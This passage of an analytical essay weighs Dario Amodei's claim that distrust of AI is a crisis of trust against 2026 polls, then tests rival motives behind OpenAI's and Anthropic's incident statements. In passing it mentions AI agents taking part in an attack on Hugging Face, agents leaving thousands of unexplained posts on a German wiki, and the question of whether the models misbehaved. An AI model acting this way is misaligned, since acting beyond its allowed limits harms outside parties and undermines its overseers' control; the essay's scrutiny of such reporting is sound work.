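In August 2026 Amodei answered critics who blame AI leaders' warnings for the public's dislike of AI. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote (quoted in Willison 2026). He argued that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the tech industry for decades, and that AI is only the latest reason. He rejected a cheerful advertising campaign because he believes most people think promises to cure cancer are deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He added that the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised.

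The polls support part of this, since they show that distrust extends well beyond the labs. In AP-NORC's survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either party over the other. Gallup's 27% figure is for businesses in general, most of which have never warned about extinction. Half the public hadn't heard of Claude in June, so Amodei's warnings can't have directly caused most people's distrust.

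But decades-old distrust can't by itself explain a sudden change. The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Annenberg found that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. These complaints are specific and fairly new, and AI leaders have warned about jobs. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The polls can't show whether people were reacting to him, to other news or to their own experience at work.

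Trends in public confidence also differ by party. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest both in late 2024 and in August 2026, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. The change of president in between probably had more to do with this than a general loss of faith in institutions, which wouldn't push the two parties in opposite directions.

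Amodei's remark about cancer fits the evidence less well. In Annenberg's survey from February and March, 57% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. Medicine was the only one of the survey's 13 subjects on which optimists outnumbered pessimists. People may still find the slogan deceptive when a company uses it, but most already believe in the benefit. A cure would not necessarily make anyone trust the company's account of a break-in.

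### Which reading fits the incident statements?

If the labs warn about danger to sell their products, we would expect them to play up their own failures. Worry about lawsuits isn't a theory of why they warn, but it probably affects their incident reports, and it would lead them to play failures down. The other readings of the warnings also lead to predictions, though less precise ones.

| The lab's supposed motive | How it should treat incidents | Evidence for | Evidence against |
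|---|---|---|---|
| Selling AI through fear | Play them up, especially the model's skill | OpenAI advertised its models' hacking ability while admitting the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' posts on a German wiki |
| Keeping rivals out | Present them as an industry problem that needs a law | OpenAI asked California for stricter rules a month after the attack | OpenAI's disclosures helped California sue it |
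| Winning the race despite sincere fears | Admit they are serious, then carry on | OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical | OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Avoiding liability | Play them down and disclose little | Anthropic first blamed its test setup more than its models | OpenAI listed the warnings its own staff had missed |
| Reporting honestly | Follow the evidence, whichever way it points | Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and graded the incidents more severely | OpenAI left the wiki out until outsiders found it |

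The simple version of the marketing theory, that labs are trying to frighten people, explains their behavior least well. A company with that aim would have had little reason to call its October incidents minimal, as Anthropic did, or to leave thousands of strange posts by AI agents for outsiders to discover. A subtler version, that a company might want its models to look powerful but not disobedient, explains more. Such a company would emphasize the models' skill and blame their surroundings. OpenAI came quite close to this in its July post, where it praised the models' abilities and avoided the question of whether they had misbehaved. Anthropic's July report fits only partly, because the company blamed the test setup but didn't advertise Claude's skill.

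Fear of liability explains the first accounts better than the later ones. Both labs' early statements tended to be narrow or mild, and the fuller versions came weeks later. But a company thinking only about lawsuits wouldn't have published a 37-page report listing dates when its staff could have stopped an attack. Outside scrutiny can explain some of that candour, since both labs knew independent investigators were looking at the same records. Honest reporting explains the later accounts, and can explain the early ones too if the labs knew less then.

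One company can easily have several of these motives, because different people write its statements. An executive may exaggerate to impress investors while a lawyer shortens the incident report and a researcher tries to get the facts right. Together they would produce strong general warnings but mild judgments of how severe the company's own incidents were. A fully honest lab would often produce the same combination, so readers can't use it to tell which kind of lab wrote the statements.

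The direction of a lab's mistakes is more informative, since an honest lab should overstate the severity of some incidents and understate that of others. The main corrections of 2026 mostly made the incidents look worse, which is some evidence that labs tend to understate them, but there have been only a few corrections, and at least Anthropic's has an innocent explanation. Internal drafts would be better evidence than further corrections. If they show that lawyers or press staff softened a grade the investigators had proposed, the charge that labs play incidents down becomes much stronger. California's lawsuit could uncover such drafts at OpenAI, and METR can ask Anthropic's employees about theirs.
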